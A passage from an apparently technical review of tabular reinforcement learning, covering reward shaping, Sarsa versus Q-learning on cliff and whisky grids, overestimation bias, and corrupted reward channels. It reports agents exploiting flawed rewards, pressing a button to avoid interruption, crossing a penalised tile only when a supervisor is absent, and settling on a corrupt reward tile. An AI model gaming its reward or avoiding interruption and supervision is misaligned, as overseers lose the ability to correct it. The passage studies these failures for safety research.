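On the two colour grids, Bacchiani ran checks of up to a million episodes with the task reward and two million with the sparse one, and neither reward produced a satisfying policy. The shaped reward produced one within 3,000 episodes. Since it has the same optimal policies as the sparse reward, the failure under the sparse reward can't come from misspecification. The agent never learned the best policy for its reward, and the potential supplied the missing credit for partial progress.

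In the whisky grid, where drinking makes the agent's later moves unreliable, the best policy under the task reward is already safe, and longer training fixed the failures. In another grid, pressing a button prevents the agent from being interrupted, and the task reward favours pressing it. Agents trained on that reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 seeds, while agents trained on the sparse or shaped reward never did. The task reward in this grid is misspecified relative to the specification, and adding a potential to it would leave pressing the button just as attractive.

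The audit also found that shaping can change which optimal policy the agent learns. The theorem permits this because it guarantees only that the set of optimal policies stays the same. In a version of FrozenLake, a common grid task with holes to avoid, the agent can pass through an optional cell that obliges it to visit a reset cell later. It can reach the goal equally well either way. Agents trained on the sparse reward were more likely to avoid the optional cell, while those trained on the shaped reward were more likely to enter it and then reset. Compared with comparable policies, the share of successful episodes in which the reset rule never applied was about 24 percentage points higher under the sparse reward and about 17 points lower under the shaped reward.

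These grids are small, and the potential was based on a complete formal description of success, which many designers don't have. Bacchiani used Sarsa only to check the FrozenLake comparison, so the large gains on the colour grids are evidence only about Q-learning.

### Potentials that the agent learns

Klassen points out that if each state's potential equals its optimal value, all optimal values under the shaped reward become zero, which makes learning easy. But anyone who already knew the optimal values would not need to learn. In their grid experiments, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate of those values. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so they estimated the expected number of steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

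Other methods estimate the potential during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential and proves that the method converges in the tabular case. Its evidence of faster learning comes from Atari games. On a grid with a reward only at the goal and a value table initialized to zero, the method can't speed up the first success, because the potential is zero everywhere until then.

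*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) derives potentials from a table of how states connect. One established table of this kind, the successor representation, records the expected number of visits to each state from a given starting state, with later visits discounted. Potentials based on it reflect the number of steps between states, so they account for walls, unlike straight-line distance. But they ignore rewards, so they may lead an agent through an area with penalties because it is on the shortest route.

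Tse and colleagues instead use the default representation, which weights each path between two states by the exponential of its total reward, so paths with large negative totals get little weight. They tested both representations on four grids with a reward of −1 per step, −20 on certain tiles and 0 at the goal. Shaping with the default representation performed better where there were low-reward areas to avoid. If every step has the same negative reward, the two representations have the same basic patterns, so the advantage depends on rewards varying from place to place. The agent also needs experience of the grid before either representation can guide it.

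Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can change during training and still preserve the optimal policies. When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward must subtract the potential that the state had when the agent arrived, or the terms in the path sum no longer cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. But a changing potential is no longer equivalent to a starting table, so there is no simple way to predict how it will affect exploration. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of dynamic shaping methods and lists as an unsolved problem the link between how fast the reward changes and how stably the agent learns.

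Automatically generated potentials can fail. *RECREG* (2026) tested two shaping methods on a grid with coloured cells and bombs. One used an automatically generated potential, and the other rewarded progress through a repeating cycle of subgoals. With the paper's own model-free learner, the potential made learning less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, while the subgoal method led to the optimal one. With a comparison learner, QL-λ, both methods made the agent settle on the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward.

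## Is Sarsa safer than Q-learning when exploring is dangerous?

Sarsa is safer during training if the agent keeps exploring and the written reward penalises the danger. Unlike Q-learning's, its target accounts for the agent's random steps, so Sarsa gives low values to cells where a random step can bring a large penalty. The usual demonstration is cliff walking, a textbook grid on which the two rules learn different routes.

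### Cliff walking

The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step earns −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. Moves are deterministic, γ is 1, and both learners use ε = 0.1.

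Q-learning learns the shortest safe route, which goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down into the goal. This takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. A route along the top row takes 17 steps. Over the 500 episodes in the textbook's learning curves, Sarsa still collects more reward per episode because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off the cliff.

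Those curves are weak evidence by themselves because they show a single smoothed run, according to an earlier caption reproduced in course material from McGill University (2026). But others have repeated the comparison. In *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, Zhong also found that Sarsa keeps away from the cliff but takes more steps. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, a Q-learning agent trained with ε = 0.3 still learned to walk right above the cliff.

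With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent has a 0.1/4 = 0.025 chance at each step of moving in a particular direction through exploration. Eleven cells on the edge route lie next to the cliff: the start, where moving right causes a fall, and the ten cells above the cliff, where moving down does. The chance of passing all eleven without a fall is 0.975¹¹, or about 0.76, so about 24% of attempts include a fall. Random steps up or back keep the agent beside the cliff for longer and raise the figure to about 26%.

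The expected return can be worked out too. Let V(c) be the expected return from the edge cell in column c, and U(c) the expected return from the cell above it. For each of the ten cells above the cliff,

V(c) = 0.925[−1 + V(c+1)] + 0.025[−1 + V(c−1)] + 0.025[−1 + U(c)] + 0.025[−100 + V(start)]

The four terms cover a step right, left, up and down. If the agent heads straight back to its route after a random step, solving one such equation per cell gives these approximate values.

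| Route | Steps | Return without exploration | Expected return with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | −52 |
| One row higher | 15 | −15 | −21 |
| Along the top | 17 | −17 | −22 |

Exploration lowers the agent's return by about 39 points per episode on the edge and by only about 5 on the top row. The row in between is narrowly the best of the three. An agent there falls only if it takes two random steps down in quick succession, and the expected loss from that is smaller than the penalty for the two extra steps the top row requires. Since the two upper routes differ by only about 1 point and a single fall loses 100, a Sarsa agent with a fixed learning rate could easily settle on either. When ε is above about 0.16, the top row is the better of the two.

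### What happens when exploration stops

The table's two columns of returns rank the routes differently, so which learner does better depends on when they are compared. During training, with exploration on, Sarsa does better by about 30 points per episode. With exploration then switched off, Q-learning's greedy policy takes 13 steps and Sarsa's takes 15 or 17, and neither agent falls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes a Q-learning agent that falls off while learning but whose Q-table reflects the optimal route.

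Q-learning's shorter route is better when the agent trains in simulation, where falls only use up computing time. A robot that trains on real ground may break something each time it falls.

A common compromise is to lower ε gradually during training. As ε approaches 0, both rules end up on the edge, since both converge to the optimal values under the conditions given earlier. Sarsa moves there later, when random steps have become rare. Using the row above the edge adds two steps, which lose 2 points. Along the edge, the agent has ten chances of falling, each with probability ε/4, and a fall loses a little over 100 points, counting the walk that the agent has to repeat. By a rough calculation, the expected losses are equal at ε ≈ 0.0075, and below that the edge is the better route even for an agent that never stops exploring.

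At that value of ε, the agent still has about a 2% chance of falling on each attempt along the edge. Sarsa still learns the edge path because it maximises expected return, and a rare fall reduces that only slightly. It does not penalise risk itself or limit the number of falls. A designer who cannot tolerate that chance of a fall has to raise the penalty or forbid the step.

*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) proves that a policy's value under fixed exploration equals its value without exploration in a modified environment that mixes the exploratory actions into every move. Sarsa with a fixed ε therefore learns the best route for a grid where the agent sometimes slips. If the agent doesn't slip in the real grid, the detour is unnecessary once training ends. If it does, Q-learning learns the detour too, because the slips are part of the environment and affect where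 the agent lands.

Keeping ε very low from the start is not always possible. In the paper's cliff experiment, where a narrow passage joined two parts of the grid, ε = 0.1 performed badly, and the experimenters had to raise ε to get enough exploration.

### Falling less by exploring differently

On the standard cliff grid, however, random exploration is unnecessary. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* compared Q-learning agents with ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a cliff grid, running 10 simulations of each. The agent with ε = 0 converged to an optimal policy, and higher values of ε only lowered the reward during training.

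The agent can do without random steps because the table starts at zero and every step is penalized, so a greedy agent tries untried actions first, as in Koenig and Simmons's analysis. It tries each step into the cliff only once. With α = 0.5, the first fall lowers the entry for that step to −50 or below. The best entry in each cell stays at −14 or higher, because no cell is more than 14 steps from the goal and entries that start above their optimal values never fall below them here. The greedy agent therefore never repeats the step.

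Only eleven steps on the grid lead into the cliff, and this agent takes each at most once, so it falls at most eleven times during training. At ε = 0.1, an agent that has settled on the path along the edge falls about 175 times in 500 episodes. Even an agent that uses the top row falls about 14 times, because every route begins in the start cell, next to the cliff. With ε = 0 the two update rules are identical, so on this grid the choice of exploration method matters more than the choice between Sarsa and Q-learning. The limit of eleven falls depends on deterministic moves and a suitable starting table. With random outcomes, an agent would have to repeat some of the dangerous steps.

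Neither rule protects an agent from dangers it has not yet met. Sarsa lowers the value of a cell beside the cliff only after a fall from that cell, or after an update that passes back the effect of an earlier fall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests for this problem with an island that the agent has to cross without touching the water, even while it is learning. The agent can observe its distance from the water. Both learners in the paper, the on-policy A2C and the off-policy Rainbow, found the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first. Neither has a mechanism for using the distance reading as a constraint. Tabular learners also lack one, though the number of times they step into the water may differ from the count for these neural networks.

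### Expected Sarsa

Sarsa learns about the cliff from rare, very large updates. Suppose the agent steps right along the edge and arrives above the fifth cliff cell, where the entries are at their optimal values of −7 for right, −9 for up and left, and −113 for down. Q-learning's target for the step is −1 − 7 = −8. Sarsa's target depends on the next action. It is −8 with probability 0.925, −10 with probability 0.05 and −114 with probability 0.025. The average, −10.75, correctly reflects the danger, but most single updates leave the danger out and one in forty greatly exaggerates it.

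Expected Sarsa uses the average directly. Its target is

r + γ Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′,b)

where π(b|s′) is the probability that the agent picks action b in the new state. In the example the target is −10.75 every time, whatever the agent does next. The agent knows its own exploration probabilities, so it has no need to estimate their effect from samples. The price is slightly more computation per step.

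*A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) proves that Expected Sarsa converges under the same conditions as Sarsa and that its updates have lower variance. In a deterministic environment its updates have no variance, so the learning rate can be as high as 1. The paper also tests Expected Sarsa, Sarsa and Q-learning on cliff walking with ε = 0.1 and learning rates from 0.1 to 1, averaging the return over the first 100 episodes (50,000 runs) and over 100,000 episodes (10 runs).

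Expected Sarsa outperformed Sarsa and Q-learning at every learning rate. Over the first 100 episodes, it did best with α = 1, while Sarsa needed a lower rate. Over 100,000 episodes, the learning rate made no difference to the average return of Expected Sarsa or Q-learning, both of which had converged long before the end. Sarsa came close to Expected Sarsa only at α = 0.1. At high learning rates, Sarsa's table entries diverged, and its average return was worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100. A designer who chooses Sarsa for its caution may therefore lose that benefit by setting a high learning rate.

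Q-learning's best learning rate over the first 100 episodes was also below 1, which surprised van Seijen and colleagues because nothing in its updates is random on this grid. Their explanation is that Q-learning first finds detours around the cliff, then improves them until they run along the edge. As the greedy route gets closer to optimal, the exploring agent becomes more likely to fall. A slightly lower learning rate keeps the agent on the detours for more of the first 100 episodes, so it collects more reward.

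The formula gives Sarsa's target on average when π is the exploring policy, and Q-learning's target when π is the greedy policy, because then only the best entry has any weight. So the caution comes entirely from the probabilities in the target.

### Whisky and gold

An off-policy rule can also be cautious in cliff walking, although many accounts attribute Sarsa's caution to its being on-policy. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) presents G-learning, whose target blends the next state's action values early in training and moves towards the best value later. The rule is off-policy because the blend does not match the policy that the agent follows. On cliff walking with ε = 0.1, G-learning learned to avoid the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa. Early in training, the blend includes the low values for stepping off the cliff, which lowers the estimated values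 of states along the edge.

The whisky-and-gold grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* further separates the possible explanations. The agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and −1 for every step. A flask of whisky on the way gives it 5, but drinking makes the agent act randomly 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The state includes whether the agent has drunk the whisky. The written reward favours the intended behaviour, which is to walk around the flask.

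Rainbow drank the whisky when trained on this grid with its usual Q-learning update, but learned to avoid it when trained with a Sarsa update. The paper attributes this to off-policy methods learning the best policy "if it could be followed", which for a drunk agent is still to walk straight to the gold. Sarsa instead learns from the return the agent actually gets when drunk.

The set-up suggests that the division between Sarsa and Q-learning is less clean. The experimenters restricted Rainbow to one-step targets because, with three-step targets, the Q-learning version also soon learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step target adds up the rewards from three actual steps before adding an estimate of later rewards, so the update reflects some of the agent's random moves.

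Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examined the question with tabular learners. In their framework, the agent's policy chooses an action, but the environment may carry out a different one. The learner sees which action the environment carried out and updates the entry for that action. Q-learning needs no change to work this way. Sarsa needs a decision, because the phrase "the next action" can now mean two things:

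- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action for its target from the agent's own policy, whether or not the environment carries it out.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment carries out.

Their version of the whisky grid is only 4 cells wide and 2 high. Random moves do less damage on such a small grid, so they biased these moves away from the gold. After a drink, a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time. The random move goes down or left with probability 0.4 each, and up or right with probability 0.1 each. A drunk agent that chooses right therefore goes right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

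In the cell to the left of the gold, a drunk agent's Q-table entry for moving right tends to 49, because the learner updates it only after the agent actually moves right, which always reaches the gold. Q-learning therefore assigns a value of 49 to arriving in this cell. Virtual Sarsa assigns almost the same value, because it draws "right" from the agent's policy nearly every time. Empirical Sarsa uses 49 only the 19% of the time that the agent actually moves right, and otherwise uses the lower entries for moving away or staying put.

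These errors add up over the route. Suppose the flask is next to the start and the gold is in the far corner of the same row. After the flask, a sober agent needs two more steps to reach the gold. A drunk agent that keeps choosing the direct route needs about 90 on average, and often more than the 100 steps an episode allows. To an agent that ignores these errors, drinking looks about 7 points better than walking around the flask, with 5 points from the whisky and 2 from the steps saved.

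In the experiment, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, and Empirical Sarsa learned to walk around it. Each learner had the same outcome in every run, though the paper gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another. A method that searches directly for the policy with the highest return, without estimating action values, also avoided the whisky.

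Langlois and Everitt conclude that how a learner responds when something alters its actions depends on the equation its table satisfies in the long run, not on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, each under its usual conditions on exploration, converge to the values that would be optimal if nothing altered the agent's actions, so both tables end up as if the whisky had no effect on the agent's control.

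The conclusion depends somewhat on what "on-policy" means. If it means learning the value of the policy that the agent follows in practice, including its stumbles, then Virtual Sarsa is not on-policy after a drink, and the old account still holds. Langlois and Everitt call it on-policy because it draws the next action from the agent's current policy. Either way, predicting whether the agent drinks requires knowing which action the program puts into the target, not just that it runs "Sarsa".

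Empirical Sarsa's equations may have no solution, because it accounts for alterations to the agent's future actions but not to its present one. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a single decision and γ = 0.9. Action 1 earns 2 and action 2 earns −2, and both end the episode. Action 3 earns 1 and returns the agent to the same choice, but if the policy always chooses action 3, the environment carries out action 2 instead. As long as the agent sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should always choose action 3. Once it does, the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent should choose action 1. No policy in this example is consistent with its own values, so the convergence theorem for Empirical Sarsa has to assume that a solution exists.

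The designer can also make Q-learning avoid the whisky by having the program record the action the agent chose, rather than the one the environment carried out. The stumbling then becomes part of the environment. Q-learning learns that choosing to move right moves the agent right only 19% of the time, just as it would learn about slippery ground. That may be why Bacchiani's Q-learning agents could learn to avoid the whisky on the original grid.

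### Does the caution extend to a bad reward?

Sarsa often behaves more cautiously than Q-learning, but the update rules give no general reason to expect it to cope better with a misspecified reward. The losses that Sarsa learns to avoid are losses of the reward as the designer wrote it. If the designer left a danger out of the reward, and the danger doesn't affect the agent's later rewards, it has no effect on what either algorithm learns.

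If the designer of the cliff grid forgot about the cliff, its ten cells would earn −1 like all the others and would not send the agent back to the start. The shortest route would then be 11 steps straight across them. Q-learning would take it, and so would Sarsa with ε = 0.1, because walking one row higher would add two steps and save only a few bumps into the bottom wall. Sarsa's detour in the original grid came entirely from the −100 and the trip back to the start.

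Sarsa is no safer than Q-learning if the reward function rewards the danger. In the grid from *Q-Learning Lab* with a pit reward of +20, Q-learning walked into a pit on every seed. A Sarsa agent with the same ε of 0.3 and γ of 0.95 should do the same. Exploration makes the walk to the pit longer, but even if every random step that did not reach a pit took the agent further away, heading for the nearest pit would be worth about 14 from the start, while the goal's reward is only 10.

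Sarsa's caution could help in one situation, when the unwanted behaviour takes the agent close to something the reward does penalise. For example, a grid might have two routes to the exit. The intended route gives a reward of 10. The other gives 12 because of a mistake in the reward, but it passes five cells from which a single wrong step ends the episode with a reward of −20. Q-learning learns to take the route that gives 12. With ε = 0.1, the chance of a wrong step on that route is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%, so an exploring agent can expect only about 0.88 × 12 − 0.12 × 20 = 8.2, ignoring delays. Sarsa therefore learns to take the intended route.

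Sarsa's protection is accidental, because Sarsa has no information about which route the designer wants. The protection disappears when ε falls below about 0.05. If the designer wants the route with a reward of 12, Sarsa avoids it for the same reason, while Q-learning takes it as intended.

These examples come from reasoning about the update rules, but a few experiments bear directly on the claim. Langlois and Everitt trained Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa on a three-state task whose reward had an exploitable flaw, and all three learned to exploit it in all 100 training runs. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the on-policy A2C and the off-policy Rainbow both exploited the flawed rewards in the boat race, tomato and box environments. In another environment, stepping on a certain tile brings a penalty of 30 when a supervisor is present and none otherwise, and both took the short cut across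 it whenever the supervisor was absent. This resembles the forgotten cliff, since the learners avoided the tile only in the episodes where the reward penalised it.

Randløv and Alstrøm's circling cyclist and Knox and Stone's stranded mountain-car agents, described earlier, also learned with forms of Sarsa. None of these studies tests tabular Sarsa against Q-learning on a grid where an unwanted reward lies beside a penalised danger, which is the only arrangement in which the two should differ. That experiment would take little compute, and its optimal policies, with and without exploration, would be easy to calculate.

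## Does either rule withstand noisy or false rewards?

Given enough data, both rules withstand random errors in the reward, but not errors that are always in the same direction. A simple example is a task in which the agent goes left or right, collects a reward, and finishes the episode. The true reward is 1 for left and 0.8 for right. Sarsa and Q-learning make identical updates here because there is no next state to value.

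Suppose a faulty sensor adds or subtracts 1 at random on every try. With a learning rate of 1/n at the nth try, each entry is the average of the rewards so far, and the errors gradually cancel. After 100 tries of each action, right still has about an 8% chance of having the higher entry. After 1,000, the chance is below 1 in 100,000. With a fixed learning rate, the errors never fully cancel, because the latest ones always keep some weight. At α = 0.1, right has the higher entry about 27% of the time, however long training lasts.

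Now suppose the sensor also reads the reward for going right 0.5 too high, so the entry for right tends to 1.3. After 10 tries of each action, left is still ahead in about a quarter of runs because of the random errors, but after 1,000 tries it is practically never ahead. The shrinking learning rate averages out the random errors but not the constant 0.5 error, so more training makes the agent more likely to choose wrongly.

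Random misreadings can also bias the average reward. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the sensor misses the goal's reward of 1 30% of the time and reports a reward of 1 on 10% of all other steps. Entering the goal from C is then worth 0.7 on average, while wandering forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the policy that maximises the reported reward never enters the goal. A designer who knows both error rates can correct this by replacing each reading r with (r − 0.1)/0.6, which averages 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020) uses a similar correction. Its reported gains with PPO on five Atari games were about 85% at an error rate of 10% and 81% at 30%, but those agents used neural networks rather than tables.

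### Why the highest entry tends to be too high

Random errors also make Q-learning overestimate values when an action leads to another state. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, which averages 0.5. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so it passes the overestimate back to the previous state.

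*Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the general rule that the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages. The excess grows with the number of actions. In the example, four actions would raise it from 0.5 to 0.875. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) also finds that the excess grows with the number of actions, for a single update whose errors follow a normal distribution.

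An overestimate that is equal everywhere does no harm, because the agent only compares entries. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, study a case where it is unequal. From the start, the agent can go to either of two states, each of which offers several actions with random rewards. If one state has k actions with the same average reward and a standard deviation of σ, and the agent has tried each about N times, the entry for going there is too high by at least

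γσ √(log₂k / (πN))

on average. Halving this bound takes four times as many tries.

For example, suppose the agent can end the episode for a reward of 0 or move to a state with 10 actions, each worth −0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 tries of each action, the highest of the ten averages is typically about 0.05, so the losing state looks better than stopping. The typical maximum falls below 0 only after about 240 tries of each. Q-learning converges to the right answer here, but errors in its estimates affect its choice for longer than they would if it used one entry at a time.

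### Two tables instead of one

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two tables, A and B, and updating one of them at random after each step. When it is A's turn, the agent finds the action with the highest entry in A but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a) ], where a* is the best action in s′ according to A

When an action ranks first in A because of a chance overestimate, its estimate in B is no more likely to be too high. In the example with two worthless actions, the average target is therefore 0, the correct value.

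The method can instead underestimate values. Suppose the two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same errors of plus or minus 1. Table A ranks the worse action first in one case out of four, so the value taken from B averages 0.75. Q-learning's maximum averages 1.25. The true value is 1, so both methods are off by 0.25.

Van Hasselt's grid has 3 × 3 cells. Each step before the last earns −12 or +10 with equal probability, which averages −1, and any action in the goal cell earns 5 and ends the episode. The best policy takes five actions and averages 0.2 per step. Q-learning performed poorly on this grid, and Double Q-learning did much better. The size of the noise helps explain the difference. If four actions are equally good and the agent has tried each 100 times, the highest of their average rewards is about 1.1 too high, which is enough to hide the average penalty of 1 for each extra step.

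Ordinary Q-learning can outperform Double Q-learning. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) reports that Double Q-learning underestimated values on a grid, and that ordinary Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.05 collected more reward. Lowering γ to 0.6 also prevented overestimation. If every state adds the same error b to its maximum, the errors accumulate to γb/(1 − γ), which is 19b at γ = 0.95 and only 1.5b at γ = 0.6. But a lower γ can change the optimal policy, as it did on the grid with pits, so adjusting the learning rate is safer.

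Döring and colleagues propose an agent that estimates how widely returns vary for each action and favours the Double Q-learning update where the variation is large. They prove that the method converges in the tabular case.

Sarsa has most of the same bias. Its target uses the next action's entry, and an ε-greedy agent usually picks the next action because its entry is the highest. With two worthless actions and ε = 0.1, Sarsa's target is too high by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.5 for Q-learning. Only exploratory choices avoid the error, so the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning shrinks as exploration decreases. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) likewise attributes the bias to most methods that update one estimate from another.

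### Noise in the agent's movements

Noise can also affect where the agent lands rather than its reward. In *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds*, Larchenko, Osinenko and colleagues (2021) tested Q-learning, Sarsa, Expected Sarsa and Double Q-learning on grids with this kind of noise. The rewards were fixed at −1 per step and 100 at the goal.

The main grid has 10 × 10 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners and an L-shaped wall that leaves two routes. One route is free of noise and takes 18 steps. The other passes through a "heated" quarter of the grid, where one to three random moves follow each move the agent chooses. These random moves made the trip slower on average, so the noise-free route was better.

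At a learning rate of about 0.09, nearly all of the successful Q-learning agents took the heated route. Above 0.4, most took the noise-free route after 300,000 steps. The other three methods showed the same pattern, and Sarsa was notably unstable. Double Q-learning had no advantage, though its second table is meant to help with noise. These comparisons exclude agents that failed to reach the goal within 500 steps. At high learning rates, such failures became more common as the heat increased, so raising the learning rate does not fully solve the problem.

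Larchenko and colleagues think the random moves act as extra exploration. They push a poorly trained agent around the heated area and sometimes on to the goal, so it learns a usable route there first and then keeps to it. A low learning rate, which helps with noisy rewards, makes the agent slow to abandon that route. With three random moves per step and α = 0.1, Q-learning needed about 5 million steps to switch to the noise-free route at ε = 0.1. When the agent moved entirely at random during training, it learned the noise-free route within 50,000 steps, so the fault was in the learning and the reward needed no correction.

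A simpler test used a line of 41 cells. The agent started in the middle and could leave at either end. The right half was heated, and a drift near the right end sometimes pushed the agent back. In one setting, after 50,000 steps, 86% of 10,000 Q-learning agents chose to go right, even though leaving by the right took about 6% longer than leaving by the left. In a similar setting, gradually reducing ε from 1 led Q-learning to the better side but helped Double Q-learning only moderately.

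### Rewards that are false in some states

More exploration is no help if the reward itself is false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this by giving each state s two rewards. The true reward Ṙ(s) expresses what the designer wants. The observed reward R̂(s) is the only one the agent receives, and a corruption function C connects the two:

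R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s may leave the reward unchanged in most states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C_s turns every true reward into the maximum. The model also covers badly chosen proxies, where the observed reward is the one the designer wrote. It measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy would.

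Everitt and colleagues first prove an impossibility result. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with another that produces the same observations but has the opposite true rewards. Suppose an agent can stay in room X, where the observed reward is always 1, or room Y, where it is always 0. In the first world the observations are true. In the second, the sensor reverses them, so X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds because it observes the same rewards. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so in at least one of them it collects t/2 or less, while the best policy there collects t. Always staying in X earns nothing in the second world, and dividing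 the time equally earns t/2 in both. The argument does not depend on how the agent learns, so no change to the update rule can remove this limit.

This assumption is extreme, since it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider much easier worlds, in which only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. A learner that maximises the observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, because a corrupt state may have the highest observed reward. Tabular Q-learning approaches this maximising behaviour in the limit. More surprisingly, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do equally badly. It can't find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs, and that state may be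 corrupt.

### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues found that a quantilising agent can do better in these easier worlds. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. With q corrupt states out of n, a suitable threshold limits the average regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this limit is about 0.06, where 1 is the worst possible regret.

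Their experiment compared this agent with Q-learning on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The agent could move or stay put, and episodes never ended. Q-learning used γ = 0.9 and ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1. A second version used softmax choice instead. The table gives the average observed and true rewards per step, in that order, over 100 runs of a million steps each.

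| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

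Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, which is the optimal policy for the reward it received. The experiment did not include Sarsa, but Sarsa would very probably do the same. A random step off a goal tile loses about as much reward as a random step off the corrupt tile, so accounting for exploration would not lead Sarsa to a different policy, as it does on the cliff grid.

The quantilising agent's results vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Since it stays on one tile, each run yields a true reward of either close to 0.9 or almost nothing. With four goal tiles, it should pick a goal tile four times in five and average 0.72, which is near the measured values. With one goal tile, it should average 0.45 at all three thresholds, because only the goal and the corrupt tile ever qualify. The measured 0.133 and 0.049 are too far below that to be chance, so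 the program probably did not choose evenly between the two tiles. The regret limit doesn't apply to this grid, because most of its tiles have low rewards.

The softmax results show that randomness alone does not protect an agent from false rewards. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which only one of many actions leads to a good state and the rest lead to a corrupt one, so an agent that chooses actions at random mostly ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead, so it has an even chance of ending up in the good one.

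On most grids, an agent can't collect a high reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, but they consider it impractical because it requires evaluating every possible policy. Its guarantee also weakens when the agent spends much of its time moving between rewarding states.

### Checking the reward from elsewhere

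An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation that could reveal a faulty sensor there. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent needs to observe each state's reward either from one state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, observations from three different states are enough, because at least two will be correct and agree. If the agent can make these observations and reach every state, it can learn the true reward function in finite expected time.

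In the shower example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot what showering is worth. Written stories about what people value could also work, since the robot can read them in many places. Watching an expert act is less reliable because it mainly reveals the value of nearby states, and the robot may misperceive the expert in the state where its sensor fails.

The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it makes the observation. It cannot correct a designer's mistake, because if the written reward gives +20 for falling into a pit, the agent reads +20 from every cell and all the votes agree. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistaken human evaluations need other assumptions. Correcting such a mistake takes a second opinion from a source that does not share it.

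A more recent paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), proposes reducing the weight of a reward when several value estimates differ or when human annotators rate the same action differently. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents on grid tasks. The value estimates come from neural networks and the annotators are simulated, so the result may not carry over to a single Q-table trained on a fixed reward. The method also assumes that a reward is unlikely to be badly wrong where the estimates and annotators agree. That assumption fails for the pit worth +20 if every annotator makes the same mistake, because there is then no disagreement to lower its weight.

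## Does a reward that works for one learner work for another?

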